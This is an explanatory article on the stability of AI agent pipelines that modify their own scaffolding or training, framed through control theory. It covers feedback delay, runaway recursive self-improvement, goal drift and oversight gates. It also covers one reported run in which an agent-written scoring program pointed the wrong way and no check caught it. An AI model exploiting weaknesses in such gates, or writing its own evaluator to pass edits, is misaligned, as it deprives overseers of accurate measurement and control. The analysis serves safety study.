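# Stability of AI Agent Pipelines That Modify Their Own Scaffolding or Training

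## What is a self-modifying agent pipeline, and what would make it stable?

A self-modifying agent pipeline is a system of software, and usually people, in which an AI agent helps to change the prompts, code, data or training that will determine its own later behaviour. An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, where it acts, sees the result and acts again. The same model answering a single question is not an agent in this sense. The *scaffolding*, or harness, is what surrounds the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, includes in the scaffolding the system prompt, the tool definitions, the memory, the library of skills, the code that coordinates them and the rules for when to stop.

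*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent at any moment as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffolding. Under its definition, an agent improves itself when its own activity produces the signal that durably changes θ or Σ. Notes kept only for the duration of one task do not count.

Engineers have long studied whether a process of this kind settles down, swings back and forth or runs away. Control theory, the mathematics of feedback, developed from this question, with steam engines, telephone amplifiers and aircraft as early cases. Its terms apply to agents fairly well, though not perfectly.

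### One change, followed round the loop

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that one operator can run from a laptop and a cloud account, with rules explicit enough to trace an edit from start to finish. The system consists of an editable "genome", which contains the prompts, tools, skills and accumulated advice, and a "kernel" that no agent can write to, which contains the scoring programs, hidden test data and budget.

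A second model, the meta agent, begins the round by reading the records of recent runs and looking for weaknesses. It then drafts one edit and states the evidence, the suspected cause and the failures the edit should fix. The kernel checks that the edit changes at most twelve files, all of them permitted, and runs the edited system on two sets of tasks, one held in and one held out. It adopts the edit only if neither score falls by more than 0.03, an allowance for noise, and the cost is at most 1.5 times that of the current version. An edit that raises the score by more than 0.3 goes live only after a person has reviewed it, presumably because so large a gain is as likely to come from a scoring error as from a real improvement.

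After the kernel adopts an edit, the changed system does the next batch of work, and the meta agent reads the records of that work before proposing another edit. This makes the pipeline a loop. A *round* is one pass through the loop, from a proposed change to that change's effect on the next proposal. In Ganesan's design, the meta agent's own prompt and procedure are also genome files, so a round can change how the meta agent proposes later edits.

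The example shows how such a loop works but little about whether it is stable. The gate rejected, on cost grounds, the system's one attempt to adopt a playbook it had written for itself, and Ganesan credits several of the project's results to changes the operator made by hand.

The round depends on the *evaluator*, which is the test, reward model, judge model or person whose score determines which changes are kept. Chen and colleagues include the evaluator in their definition of self-improvement because "better" has no meaning without a way to measure it.

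### Four loops, from seconds to months

Pipelines differ in what a round changes and in how long it takes. Four cases cover most of them.

| What changes | Usual length of a round | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The answer to one task | Seconds | Until the task ends |
| The scaffolding | Minutes to hours | Until a later edit undoes it |
| The weights | Days to weeks | Until further training or a rollback |
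| The research process that builds the next model | Months | Across generations of models |

An agent that writes a program, runs the tests and fixes what failed is working in the answer loop. It changes neither its weights nor its scaffolding, so strictly speaking it does not modify itself, but the slower loops use the records it leaves. The Infinity Machine's edits belong to the scaffolding loop, as do those of the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code.

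Ren and colleagues describe scaffolding edits as faster and easier to reverse than weight updates, which cost more and shift behaviour across every task at once. *SIA* (2026), which presents a system that updates both, reports that scaffolding edits mostly concern software hygiene, such as parsing and retries, and rarely yield reasoning that the base model could not have produced with a different prompt. If that holds generally, scaffolding edits can improve an agent only up to a limit, and raising that limit requires weight updates.

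The times in the table reflect current practice and can change. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI model, collects billions of tokens of user interactions, distils them into reward signals, updates the model's weights, checks the result against its test suites and releases it, all in about five hours. At that pace, retraining is about as fast as scaffolding edits, and an overseer who notices a shift in behaviour may not be able to tell which loop caused it. *CARE* (2026) describes a similar overlap in a customer-service agent that retrains on its own failures. Business owners revise its prompts, tools and procedures on their own schedule, so a revision can happen during a training round.

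The slowest loop runs through a whole laboratory. *Rehearse* (2026) describes a miniature version, known as autoresearch, which consists of proposing a modification, running a full training job, and keeping the change if the metric improves. The full loop also includes researchers, computing clusters, safety tests and release decisions. AI already does much of the work in it. Chen and colleagues relay a report that by May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing over 80% of the code the company merged.

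### The pipeline as a control system

A boiler on a timer burns for an hour whatever the weather. Engineers call this open-loop control because the result doesn't affect the action. A thermostat closes the loop by measuring the room's temperature, comparing it with a setting and switching the boiler on or off. The University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* course uses the thermostat to introduce the standard parts of a feedback loop, each of which has a counterpart in a self-modifying pipeline.

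| Part | In a heated house | In a self-modifying pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| System being steered (the "plant") | The room | The agent, weights and scaffolding together |
| Sensor | The thermometer | The evaluator |
| Controller | The switch that compares reading and setting | Whatever decides on edits |
| Actuator | The boiler | The edit or training run that carries out the decision |
| Target | 20 °C | A score, or a specification of good behaviour |
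| Disturbance | An open door, a cold night | New kinds of task, noisy tests, policies that outsiders revise |

A thermostat has a setting at which the error is zero and the boiler can switch off. The analogy is weak here because most self-improvement pipelines pursue a higher score without end, so their target gives the controller no point at which to stop. Stability has to come from the acceptance rule, the budget, or the growing difficulty of finding further gains.

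Authors also disagree about which component goes in which row. In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) treat the codebase as a coding agent's plant, the language model as the regulator and the test results as the feedback. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) treats the scaffolding as the controller and the bare model as an open-loop component that cannot correct itself. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026) compares control-theoretic papers whose controlled variables range from the choice of tool to the harness code itself. Much of the disagreement arises because the papers describe different loops. Scaffolding is part of the controller while an agent works on a task, but it is the plant when a meta agent rewrites it.

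In a house, the thermometer, the switch and the room are separate objects, but a self-modifying pipeline can give several of these roles to one model. The Infinity Machine's meta agent is the controller, and it is also part of the plant because its prompt can be edited. In the system's autonomous mode, agents also write the scoring program, which is the sensor. *CARE* keeps the roles more separate. An outside model diagnoses the failures and a person approves each promotion of a new version, so the paper describes the system as self-improving but not autonomous.

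*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) makes a related distinction between *autonomy*, which is acting without outside help under a fixed control law, and *agency*, which is the authority to change that law while running. For example, a thermostat has complete autonomy but no agency. The paper defines five levels of agency, from fixed rules to a system that redesigns its own architecture and objectives.

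*Corrective feedback*, or negative feedback, pushes against a deviation, as a thermostat does when the room cools. In the simplest controller, the push u is proportional to the gap between the target r and the reading y, so u = K(r − y), where K is the strength of the response. *Amplifying feedback*, or positive feedback, adds to a deviation. A microphone too near its loudspeaker picks up a cough, the loudspeaker plays it louder, and the microphone picks that up in turn. Reversing a sign can turn corrective feedback into amplifying feedback, so a thermostat with its wires crossed would heat a warm room. In one of the Infinity Machine's autonomous runs, the agent-written score pointed the wrong way, and none of the system's checks caught it.

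*Loop gain* is the size of the change that comes back after one trip around the loop, relative to the change that started it. It depends on every part of the loop, so it differs from the controller's K. If each pass through the microphone and loudspeaker returns half the sound, the cough comes back at 0.5, 0.25 and then 0.125 of its original loudness, and dies away. If each pass returns 1.2 times the sound, the tenth echo is about six times as loud as the cough, and the howl grows until the amplifier reaches its limit.

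Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies similar reasoning to the research loop, with a "recursive reproduction number" R = χa/σ. In this formula, a is how much a gain in AI research ability raises later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, review and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small gains compound from one generation to the next when R is above 1 and fade when it is below 1. In the basic model, extra computing power or staff speeds up progress without changing R, so fast progress does not prove self-amplification. This result comes from a model, and Burtsev notes that existing evaluations do not yet identify how much a better AI researcher raises the productivity of the next round.

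*Recursive self-improvement* means improvement that also makes a system better at improving itself further. A pipeline can tune the same prompt a hundred times without gaining that ability. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, another survey, by Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), found that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that studies up to September 2026 did not establish that improvement reliably accelerates.

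*Delay* is the time, or the number of rounds, between an error and its correction. If a shower responds slowly to its tap, someone who finds the water cold may keep turning the tap until, ten seconds later, the water scalds. Each turn was in the right direction, but the delay led to too many of them. *Physical AI* (2026) states that negative feedback is not synonymous with stability, and FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the companion page to a textbook on feedback, adds that feedback can itself cause instability and can carry the sensor's noise into the system. A loop's *stability margin* is how much more gain or delay it could take before it stopped settling.

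A quantity is *bounded* if it stays within a stated range for as long as the loop runs. For example, a working thermostat might keep a room between 19 and 21 °C all winter. Limiting the change at each step does not guarantee that a quantity stays bounded. Under a rule like Ganesan's, which lets an edited version cost up to 1.5 times as much as the version it replaces, five successive edits at the limit would multiply the cost by about 7.6.

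A state is *observable* if overseers can work it out from the measurements they receive. One can infer a bedroom's temperature from a thermometer in the hall if the door is open and one knows how heat moves through the house. With the door shut, the bedroom may freeze while the hall reads 20 °C. The Infinity Machine's kernel records the agents' tool calls itself and never relies on an agent's report of what it ran, which is meant to keep the agents' actions observable.

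### Where the idea comes from

James Watt adapted the centrifugal governor, already used in mills, to the steam engine in 1788. James Clerk Maxwell's first theoretical study of steam-engine governors followed only in 1868, when more than 75,000 of them were at work in England, according to the University of Illinois course. In the 1940s and 1950s, Norbert Wiener and Ross Ashby extended the study of feedback to animals, machines and adaptive behaviour in general, under the name of cybernetics. Amplifying feedback entered the discussion of AI in 1965 with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good. He reasoned that a machine more intelligent than people could design better machines, whose successors would be better still, and he expected an "intelligence explosion". In present terms, he assumed a loop gain above one. Ren and colleagues point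 out that he offered no formal mechanism for it.

In the LessWrong post *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, Worley (2024) argued that an open-loop AI needs someone else to improve it, which gives a person a chance to apply judgement that a closed-loop AI does not provide. Worley proposed a moratorium on autonomous systems without a human in the loop, especially AIs that improve themselves or train other AIs, and guessed that it might make the world 20% safer. Worley also acknowledged some difficulties: no real system is fully open-loop, two open-loop systems can combine into a closed one, and a language model with frozen weights may still close a loop through its memory.

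One commenter on *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* argued that closing a loop requires feeding back an evaluation of the outputs as well as the outputs themselves. According to another comment, factories have used neural networks for closed-loop control since the mid-1990s, and engineers there cap the speed, direction and size of every adjustment. A cap like this on how often or how much a system may change is a *rate limit*. Worley's remedy is closer to a *checkpoint*, where the loop stops until a person approves the next step.

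### Three meanings of "stable"

Stability in a self-modifying system can mean any of three things, and a system can have one without the others.

"Stable" may mean that the pipeline stops changing. The loop has then reached a *fixed point*, a state that it reproduces unchanged, because the meta agent finds nothing more to edit or retraining returns the same model. A fixed point isn't necessarily good, just as a thermostat whose thermometer reads three degrees too high will hold a room steady but too cold. An unchanging pipeline can also start to behave unacceptably when its environment changes. While one version of *CARE* is serving customers, its weights stay fixed but company policy changes, and the model has to follow the new policy from its instructions alone.

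Calling a pipeline stable may mean that its behaviour stays within a range. This is close to the textbook sense in FBSwiki, where a system is stable if bounded disturbances give bounded errors. Wang and colleagues use the biological term homeostasis for a system that varies a good deal but keeps returning to a viable region. An agent could rewrite its tools every night and still be stable in this sense.

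Stability may also mean that the system's goals stay the same. *SAHOO* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from capability and proposes a Goal Drift Index that combines several signals, including shifts in vocabulary, structure and the statistics of the output. Goals and behaviour do not always change together. In an experiment in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), coding agents with written statements of values worked on ALE-Bench, a set of hard optimisation problems. The statement was fixed in some runs, and in others the agent could revise it every round. The spread between the six groups' average final scores was three times as wide with fixed values as with editable ones. Performance was therefore more similar when the stated values could change. The edited statements became longer and more specific to the task, although this observation rests on a preliminary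 reading, and a written statement need not be what drives an agent. Values can also persist while behaviour differs. In the 54 runs of *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), some models stopped editing themselves and others did not, but a shared core of values remained.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* uses "stability" in another sense, to mean that expected progress toward a goal does not decrease. This usage can mislead, because a loop that improved faster and faster without limit would count as stable, even though most people would call it a runaway.

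Control theory is most useful for studying whether a pipeline settles and whether it stays within a range, because both concern a measurable quantity. It applies to goals only where a number tracks them, and it is an open question whether an index of vocabulary and output statistics does.

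## When does such a loop settle, oscillate or run away?

Whether a feedback loop settles, oscillates or runs away depends on how strongly it responds to an error, how old the error is when the response arrives, and whether the error grows by itself in the meantime. Three one-line toy models show these effects. Each tracks a single number, with a fixed delay, no noise and a response proportional to what the loop measures. The stability limits are proven for these equations, but whether a real pipeline resembles any of them has to be measured.

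### Correcting an error that is already old

Suppose an agent refuses too many harmless requests, and each night its pipeline edits the system prompt to push the refusal rate back towards a target. The error e is the gap between the actual rate and the target. In each round the edit takes away a fraction k of the error that the latest evaluation shows, but that evaluation describes the agent as it was d rounds ago:

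next error = error now − k × (error d rounds ago), or e(n+1) = e(n) − k·e(n−d)

The number k is the loop gain. The delay might come from a slow test suite or a queue for human review. It can also come from the agent, since Eslami and Yu count reasoning and tool use as sources of delay in a control loop.

With no delay, each round multiplies the error by 1 − k. At k = 0.5 the error halves each round, and at k = 1 it vanishes in one round. At k = 1.5 the edits overshoot, so an error of 1 becomes −0.5, then 0.25, but it still shrinks towards zero. At k = 2 the error alternates between 1 and −1 indefinitely, and above 2 the oscillations grow.

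A delay of one round can make the loop oscillate or run away. Take k = 1, which was ideal without the delay, and start from two rounds with an error of 1. The next error is 1 − 1 = 0, but the pipeline then corrects for the previous evaluation, which showed an error of 1, so the error becomes 0 − 1 = −1. The sequence 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 repeats forever. With k = 0.5, the same start gives 1, 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25, −0.125, 0, and the swings fade. With k = 1.2, they grow by about 10% a round.

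*A note on difference-delay equations* (Levin and May, 1976), a population biology paper, shows that the loop settles if and only if k lies between 0 and 2 sin(π / (2(2d+1))).

| Delay d (rounds) | A steady error fades without overshoot up to k = | The loop settles for k below | Length of one swing at the limit (rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.618 | 10 |
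| 5 | 0.067 | 0.285 | 22 |

The formula follows from the loop's behaviour at the limit, where the error oscillates in a wave of constant height. This happens when each correction lags a quarter of a cycle behind the error, so that the correction is strongest as the error passes through zero. The lag is d + ½ rounds, because a correction acts over the step from one round to the next. A full cycle therefore lasts 4d + 2 rounds. The largest step between neighbouring rounds is then 2 sin(π / (4d+2)) times the wave's height, and it must equal the largest correction, which is k times the height. For long delays the limit on k is close to π / (2d+1), so doubling the delay roughly halves it.

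Real pipelines steer more than one quality at a time, and an edit that reduces refusals may also change the agent's tone or accuracy. *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0* (Matsunaga, 1999) analyzes two linked errors where the correction points at an angle to the error it should remove. A poorly aimed correction has to be much weaker to keep the loop stable, especially when it is also late. If it is 60 degrees off, the limit on its strength k falls from 2 to 1 with no delay, and from 1 to 0.35 with a delay of one round. At 90 degrees, no positive k keeps the loop stable.

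The single-error equation also describes a common way of training neural networks, in which many machines share the work and each calculates its adjustment from a copy of the weights that the others have since changed. In *At Stability's Edge*, Giladi, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2019) showed that, near a solution, the average error in the steepest direction follows this recurrence, with k equal to the learning rate (the size of each training step) times the steepness. To test the limit, they trained an image classifier without delay for 10,000 passes through the data, then switched on a delay, changed the learning rate and watched whether the network left its solution. The largest learning rate at which it stayed fell in inverse proportion to the delay, as the formula predicts. In their numerical analysis, the same rule held when the delay varied at random, with the average delay in place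 of d. This is good evidence that the equation can describe a real training process, although that process had a fixed objective and no agent choosing its own changes.

### How much room is left

Suppose the refusal loop runs with k = 0.3 and a delay of two rounds. The limit on k at that delay is 0.618, so the gain could rise by a factor of 2.06, called the *gain margin*, before the loop stopped settling. The *delay margin* is the extra delay the loop could take and still settle. Here it is two rounds, because the limit is 0.347 at d = 4 but falls below 0.3, to 0.285, at d = 5.

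Reducing one margin also reduces the other. If k rises to 0.4, the loop tolerates a delay of at most three rounds. This matters because the owner of a pipeline seldom knows k. An edit expected to remove 30% of the excess refusals might remove 70%, which exceeds the limit for a delay of two rounds.

A loop within its stability limits can still amplify some disturbances. In *Feedback Fundamentals*, Åström (2020) measures this with maximum sensitivity, the largest factor by which feedback amplifies a disturbance at any frequency. If it is 2 or less, the gain can at least double before the loop becomes unstable. For k = 0.3 and d = 2, maximum sensitivity is about 2.15, and it occurs for disturbances that repeat roughly every twelve rounds. If users' requests shifted back and forth at that pace, the corrections would about double the swing in the refusal rate. Åström compares the general trade-off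 to a water bed, because pushing sensitivity down at one frequency makes it rise at another.

The obvious remedies are to make smaller corrections or shorten the delay. Engineers can also impose a dwell time, a minimum wait between changes, so that they can see the effect of one correction before making the next.

### When the loop feeds itself

In the second model, feedback adds to the level instead of opposing it:

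next level = level now + g × (level d rounds ago)

The level could be an agent's skill at improving agents, with g the extra skill per round that each unit of existing skill produces. If the starting level and g are both positive, the level grows without limit, whatever the delay. Every round adds to the level, so it never falls below its starting value. Each round therefore adds at least g times that value, and the level eventually passes any bound.

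Delay does slow the growth. If the level settles into multiplying by z each round, z satisfies z^(d+1) = z^d + g for a delay of d rounds. With g = 0.5, z is 1.5 with no delay, about 1.37 with a delay of one round, and about 1.30 with a delay of two. The level then doubles in about 1.7, 2.2 and 2.7 rounds respectively. Even with a delay of five rounds, it doubles in under four.

In the corrective loop, the error can change sign before a correction arrives, so the correction pushes in the wrong direction. That can't happen here because the level only rises and never changes sign. A push based on an old reading is smaller than one based on a new reading, but it has the same direction.

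The result also covers levels that partly fade. Suppose a fraction λ of the level survives each round and a fraction δ returns after a delay. *Pantograph Difference Equations* (2026) proves that the level fades if λ + δ is below 1 and cannot settle to zero if the sum is above 1, even when the delay lengthens over time. With 90% surviving each round, the loop dies out if 5% returns but grows if 20% does. Feyzmahdavian, Charalambous and Johansson (2013), in *Exponential Stability of Homogeneous Positive Systems of Degree One With Time-Varying Delays*, proved a broader version for positive systems, where no quantity can go below zero. In the systems they studied, a bounded delay affects how fast the level settles but not whether it does.

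In Burtsev's model of AI research, too, the threshold at which gains begin to compound, R = 1, doesn't depend on the delay τ between an improvement and its effect on later research. Above the threshold, a longer delay lowers the maximum growth rate but doesn't stop gains from compounding. However much computing power or staff a laboratory adds, a small gain can grow at a rate of at most ln R / τ, so it multiplies by no more than R in each delay period. With R = 1.5 and a delay of six months, a gain could grow by at most 50% every six months.

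One important exception is that a delay can sometimes create the amplification. This seems to happen in the reinforcement learning of language models, where a model writes answers, a checker scores them and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. To save time, many systems let one copy of the model write while another learns, and refresh the writing copy only occasionally. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate and the number of updates between refreshes, S, on two small Llama models. The largest stable learning rate fell roughly as 1/S, so doubling S roughly halved it.

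This failure differs in kind from the corrective loop's limit, although the two look alike. In the explanation Song and colleagues propose, out-of-date answers bias each update, and the bias grows with the lag and reinforces the direction in which the weights have already moved, so the delay helps set the gain of an amplifying loop. The result is a steady drift, without oscillation, that ends in an abrupt fall in reward. *GAC* (2026) reports results consistent with this from experiments on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with lags of 0, 8, 16 and 32 steps. Training became less stable as the lag grew, and successive updates lined up with each other before a collapse, whereas overcorrection should have made them reverse. The drift mechanism is still a model fitted to the pattern, and its assumption that the bias reinforces earlier movement has not been proved for this kind of training.

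These failures can be hard to anticipate. In an experiment in *Stale but Stable* (2026), a run with a lag of 1 held a benchmark score near 0.30. The same set-up with a lag of 8 did better at first, reaching about 0.34, but fell to about 0.14 by step 449. Lowering the learning rate may only delay collapse. Among the runs that collapsed, Song and colleagues found that the number of updates before collapse was inversely proportional to the learning rate. If the rate is still above the limit after being halved, the run therefore collapses after about twice as many updates.

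### Correcting something that grows

The third model combines growth and correction. Imagine that an agent has written a mistaken rule into its memory and copies it into new notes, so that the number of bad notes grows by 20% a round. The pipeline deletes notes in proportion to the number that the last audit found:

next error = a × (error now) − k × (error d rounds ago)

The growth factor a is 1.2 here and is unrelated to the a in Burtsev's formula. The correction must outpace the growth, so k must exceed a − 1. As in the first model, the delay also sets an upper limit on k. As the delay lengthens, this upper limit falls until it reaches the lower limit, a − 1.

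| Delay (rounds) | Values of k that hold an error growing 20% a round |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 to 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.2 to 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.2 to 0.27 |
| 5 | None |

S. A. Kuruklis published the full conditions in 1994, and Čermák's *A note on asymptotic stability conditions for a three-term linear difference equation* restates them. One condition is that a must be below 1 + 1/d.

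The loop can settle only if a is below 1 + 1/d, whatever the correction strength k. To prove this, suppose the error is multiplied by some number z each round, where z may be complex, as it is when the error oscillates. Then z must be a root of z^(d+1) − a·z^d + k, and the loop settles only if every root lies inside the circle of radius 1 around zero. By the Gauss–Lucas theorem, if all the roots of a polynomial lie inside a circle, so do all the roots of its derivative. The derivative here is (d+1)z^d − a·d·z^(d−1), which has a root at z = ad/(d+1). That root lies inside the circle only if a is below (d+1)/d, or 1 + 1/d. Because k is a constant, it does not appear in the derivative, so the limit on a is the same for every k.

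If an error grows by 20% a round, the correction can lag by at most four rounds. The limit is 19 rounds for 5% growth and one round for 50% growth. An error that doubles every round can be controlled only if the correction responds to its current size.

In practice, the delay has to be well below the theoretical limit. At a delay of four rounds, k has to lie between 0.2 and 0.27, so even a well-chosen value fails if the true strength of the correction is about 15% higher or lower than expected. Åström shows that under any linear controller, the maximum sensitivity is at least e^(pτ), where p is the continuous rate at which an error grows and τ is the delay. In a worked example, he requires pτ to stay below 0.33. Growth of 20% a round corresponds to p = 0.18, so by that standard the delay should be less than two rounds.

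Åström's example is a stick balanced upright on a hand. A short stick falls faster than a long one, so it leaves less time to react. With a neural delay of 0.07 seconds, a person can comfortably balance a stick longer than about half a metre. A camera-based machine with a delay of 0.02 seconds can balance one of 4 centimetres.

### What prediction can add

The corrections so far use an old reading as if it were current. A *predictive controller* first estimates the present error. It takes the reading from d rounds ago, applies d rounds of growth and subtracts the effect of the corrections made since then. If its model of the system is exactly right, the stability condition no longer depends on the delay, and the loop is stable for any k between a − 1 and a + 1. An error growing by 20% a round could then be controlled with a delay of either five or fifty rounds.

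The controller's estimate depends on an accurate model of how fast the error grows. If the true growth is 20% per round and the controller's model uses 25%, its estimate of the uncorrected error is 23% too high after five rounds and 50% too high after ten. The estimate also leaves out any faults that have arisen since the last reading. If readings arrive five rounds late, a new fault growing at 20% per round reaches about two and a half times its original size before it appears in one. The forecast multiplies any measurement error in the reading by the same factor.

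Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, prove that the worst-case amplification of measurement noise is at least e^(pτ) for any controller, including a predictive one. With their figures for an arm and a visual delay of 0.3 seconds, the factor is at least 2.6 for a one-metre stick and 6.7 for a 25-centimetre stick. They also argue that an unstable system inevitably shows growing oscillation as it loses robustness.

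A further limit applies when the designer does not know the delay exactly. Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, proved that for a process with a steadily growing error, no fixed linear controller can tolerate unknown delays beyond 2/p. At 20% a round, that is about 11 rounds, roughly twice what a simple proportional correction allows. They warn that a controller close to this bound may have poor margins in other respects and is not a practical design. Controllers whose settings vary over time can tolerate longer delays. A process that is stable when left alone has no such limit, because a controller that does nothing tolerates any delay.

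Prediction therefore helps most when someone has a good model of the process and a reliable figure for the delay. The physics of a stick is well known. In a self-modifying pipeline, it is much harder to forecast how a prompt edit or a batch of training data will affect an agent's behaviour several rounds later, after other edits have changed the agent. The forecast will probably be least accurate when the pipeline is changing fastest.

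### Levelling off

In the amplifying model g never changes, so growth never stops. In a real loop the gain may fall as the system improves, because the easy improvements come first or because the measure has a maximum. Engineers call this *saturation*. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a theoretical treatment of coding agents, describes the simplest case. If a score cannot exceed 1 and the agent starts at 0.6, its total future gain cannot exceed 0.4, so it could gain 0.05 a round for at most eight rounds.

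The same work proves that frozen weights put a ceiling of this kind on what scaffolding edits can achieve, but the gains need not shrink smoothly on the way. In one example, an agent writes a script that isolates tests and reuses it in later rounds, which lets it find patches that it previously had no way to check. Knowing that the weights are frozen is therefore not enough to tell how far away the ceiling is.

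Burtsev's model levels off because research gets harder as a field approaches the limit of its current methods. In one scenario, R starts at 0.75, rises above 1 about a tenth of the way to the limit, peaks near 1.06 and drops below 1 again about three tenths of the way. This brief, weak period of amplification, together with the ordinary feedback before and after it, brings the halfway point forward from 24 years to about 13. A scientific breakthrough could move the limit outwards and start another such period. Burtsev chose the numbers to show how the mechanism works, not to make forecasts.

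Levelling off isn't the same as settling, because delay matters again near a ceiling. A small change to the amplifying model shows why:

next level = level now + g × (old level) × (1 − old level / ceiling)

Far below the ceiling, the last bracket is close to 1, so the loop behaves like the amplifying one and a delay only slows the climb. Close to the ceiling, the gap between level and ceiling follows the corrective model with k = g, so a long enough delay stops the level from settling. With g = 0.5 and a delay of two rounds, the level overshoots and then settles, because g is below the limit of 0.618. With a delay of three rounds, the limit falls to 0.445 and the level keeps oscillating. If it starts at 10 under a ceiling of 100, it ends up swinging between about 60 and 125, once every 14 rounds.

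Most measured self-improvement loops seem to level off. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (July 2026), a theoretical paper with a review of the evidence, concluded that current self-improvement "consistently saturates". Some of the studies behind that conclusion date from 2023 and 2024 and tested much weaker models, so the conclusion is better supported for those models than for later ones. *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) also describes rapid early gains followed by smaller ones, and argues that a loop at that stage needs outside information because more rounds of the same feedback add little.

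The evaluator can also cause a flat curve. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes a training loop that measures improvement per unit of added data and declares a plateau when the smoothed figure stays below a threshold for several rounds. The plateau may mean that the model cannot improve further, or that the test no longer reveals the model's weaknesses. The loop therefore changes the test before stopping, moving first to a finer diagnosis of the failures, then to harder examples, and then to related tasks.

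## What has been proved about controllers that change themselves, and does it apply to language-model agents?

In the toy models above, the correction strength k and the growth factor a did not change. A self-modifying pipeline can alter both while it runs, because an edit may change how the agent responds to the next error. Control engineers have studied *adaptive control* since the 1950s, in which a controller adjusts its own settings as it learns how the system it controls behaves.

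### How a self-tuning controller can fail

By the end of the 1970s, several groups had proved that their adaptive controllers were stable. The proofs required the designer to know certain facts about the plant's structure exactly, including how directly its output responds to an input. But real machines have fast behaviour that the designer's model leaves out, such as the flexing of a wing. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) showed that in such machines an adaptive controller can become unstable under disturbances that cannot destabilise a fixed linear one.

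The problem comes from the learning rule. A typical adaptive controller changes a setting at a rate proportional to the error multiplied by the measured output. If a small hum gets into the measurements, it appears in both the error and the output, so their product includes the hum squared. A square is never negative, so this term has an average above zero. The controller keeps adding up these products, and the setting drifts in one direction for as long as the hum lasts.

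In one simulation, the controller's feedback gain started at −0.65. The equations imply that the loop would be stable if the gain were fixed at any value between about −17 and 0.5. The simulation held the target constant and added a steady wave as a disturbance. The output seemed to settle into a small, regular error, but the gain kept drifting until the loop became unstable after several hundred seconds. A weaker disturbance only delayed the failure. Halving the part of the disturbance that reached the output would make the controller last about four times as long.

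Rohrs and colleagues proved that the learning rule has infinite gain, meaning that the size of its output can exceed any fixed multiple of the size of its input. They then argued heuristically that this leads to instability, and supported the argument with simulations. The output would have shown nothing wrong until late, but a record of the gain would have shown the drift from the start.

In a commentary printed with the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, Åström offered another explanation. A constant target provides enough information to determine one setting, but the controller was adjusting two. Many pairs of settings fitted the data equally well, so disturbances could push the controller from one pair to the next until it reached a dangerous one. He suggested adding more informative inputs, or switching adaptation off when the data are poor. A pipeline that tunes a prompt thousands of words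 long against a single score may have the same weakness, since many prompts can earn the same score, but this is only an analogy.

Rohrs and colleagues advised engineers to use the existing adaptive controllers only where they could fall back on a controller known to be stable. Researchers then developed more robust learning rules, and industry now uses adaptive control widely, according to a timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021). One remedy confines the adapted settings to a fixed range, which limits their total movement. A cap on each step would not have stopped the drift in the simulation, because every step was small. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, uses a version of the fixed range to make adaptive control robust to unmodelled behaviour, for linear plants whose full state the controller can measure.

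### The X-15 accident

On 15 November 1967 an X-15, an American rocket plane with an adaptive controller, broke up in flight, killing its pilot. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

The MH-96 controller raised its gain until it detected signs of oscillation, then lowered it. This kept the gain as high as possible, which left little stability margin. Pilots generally rated the aircraft with the MH-96 at least as highly as the two X-15s with fixed gains. On the day of the accident, an electrical fault in an onboard experiment disturbed the controls, and the aircraft drifted off its heading and fell into a spin at five times the speed of sound. The pilot recovered, but the control system then entered a *limit cycle*, a self-sustaining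 oscillation of roughly constant size, which prevented him from pulling out of the dive.

Later analyses differ on how much the controller was to blame. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced much of the accident in a simulation by assuming that one control surface had lost 80% of its effect. Their reconstruction of the MH-96 failed under that fault, while a modern adaptive controller recovered. But they had no flight recording from the crash, and their model did not reproduce the pilot's recovery from the spin. NASA (2015) describes a combination of failures that also included a confusing instrument and poor communication with the ground. Engineers had considered the limit cycle harmless by itself.

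The accident is therefore weak evidence against adaptation in general. It better illustrates the danger of running with almost no margin, where one more fault may be too much. For its Space Launch System rocket, NASA later designed an adaptive element that adjusts the gain of a fixed controller and has a direct link to classical stability margins. In 2013, test pilots flew more than 100 rocket-like trajectories with it in a fighter jet.

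### Switching between stable configurations

Adaptive controllers mostly change their settings gradually. Agent pipelines also make abrupt changes, such as replacing one prompt with another, and these can make the pipeline unstable even if every configuration is stable by itself.

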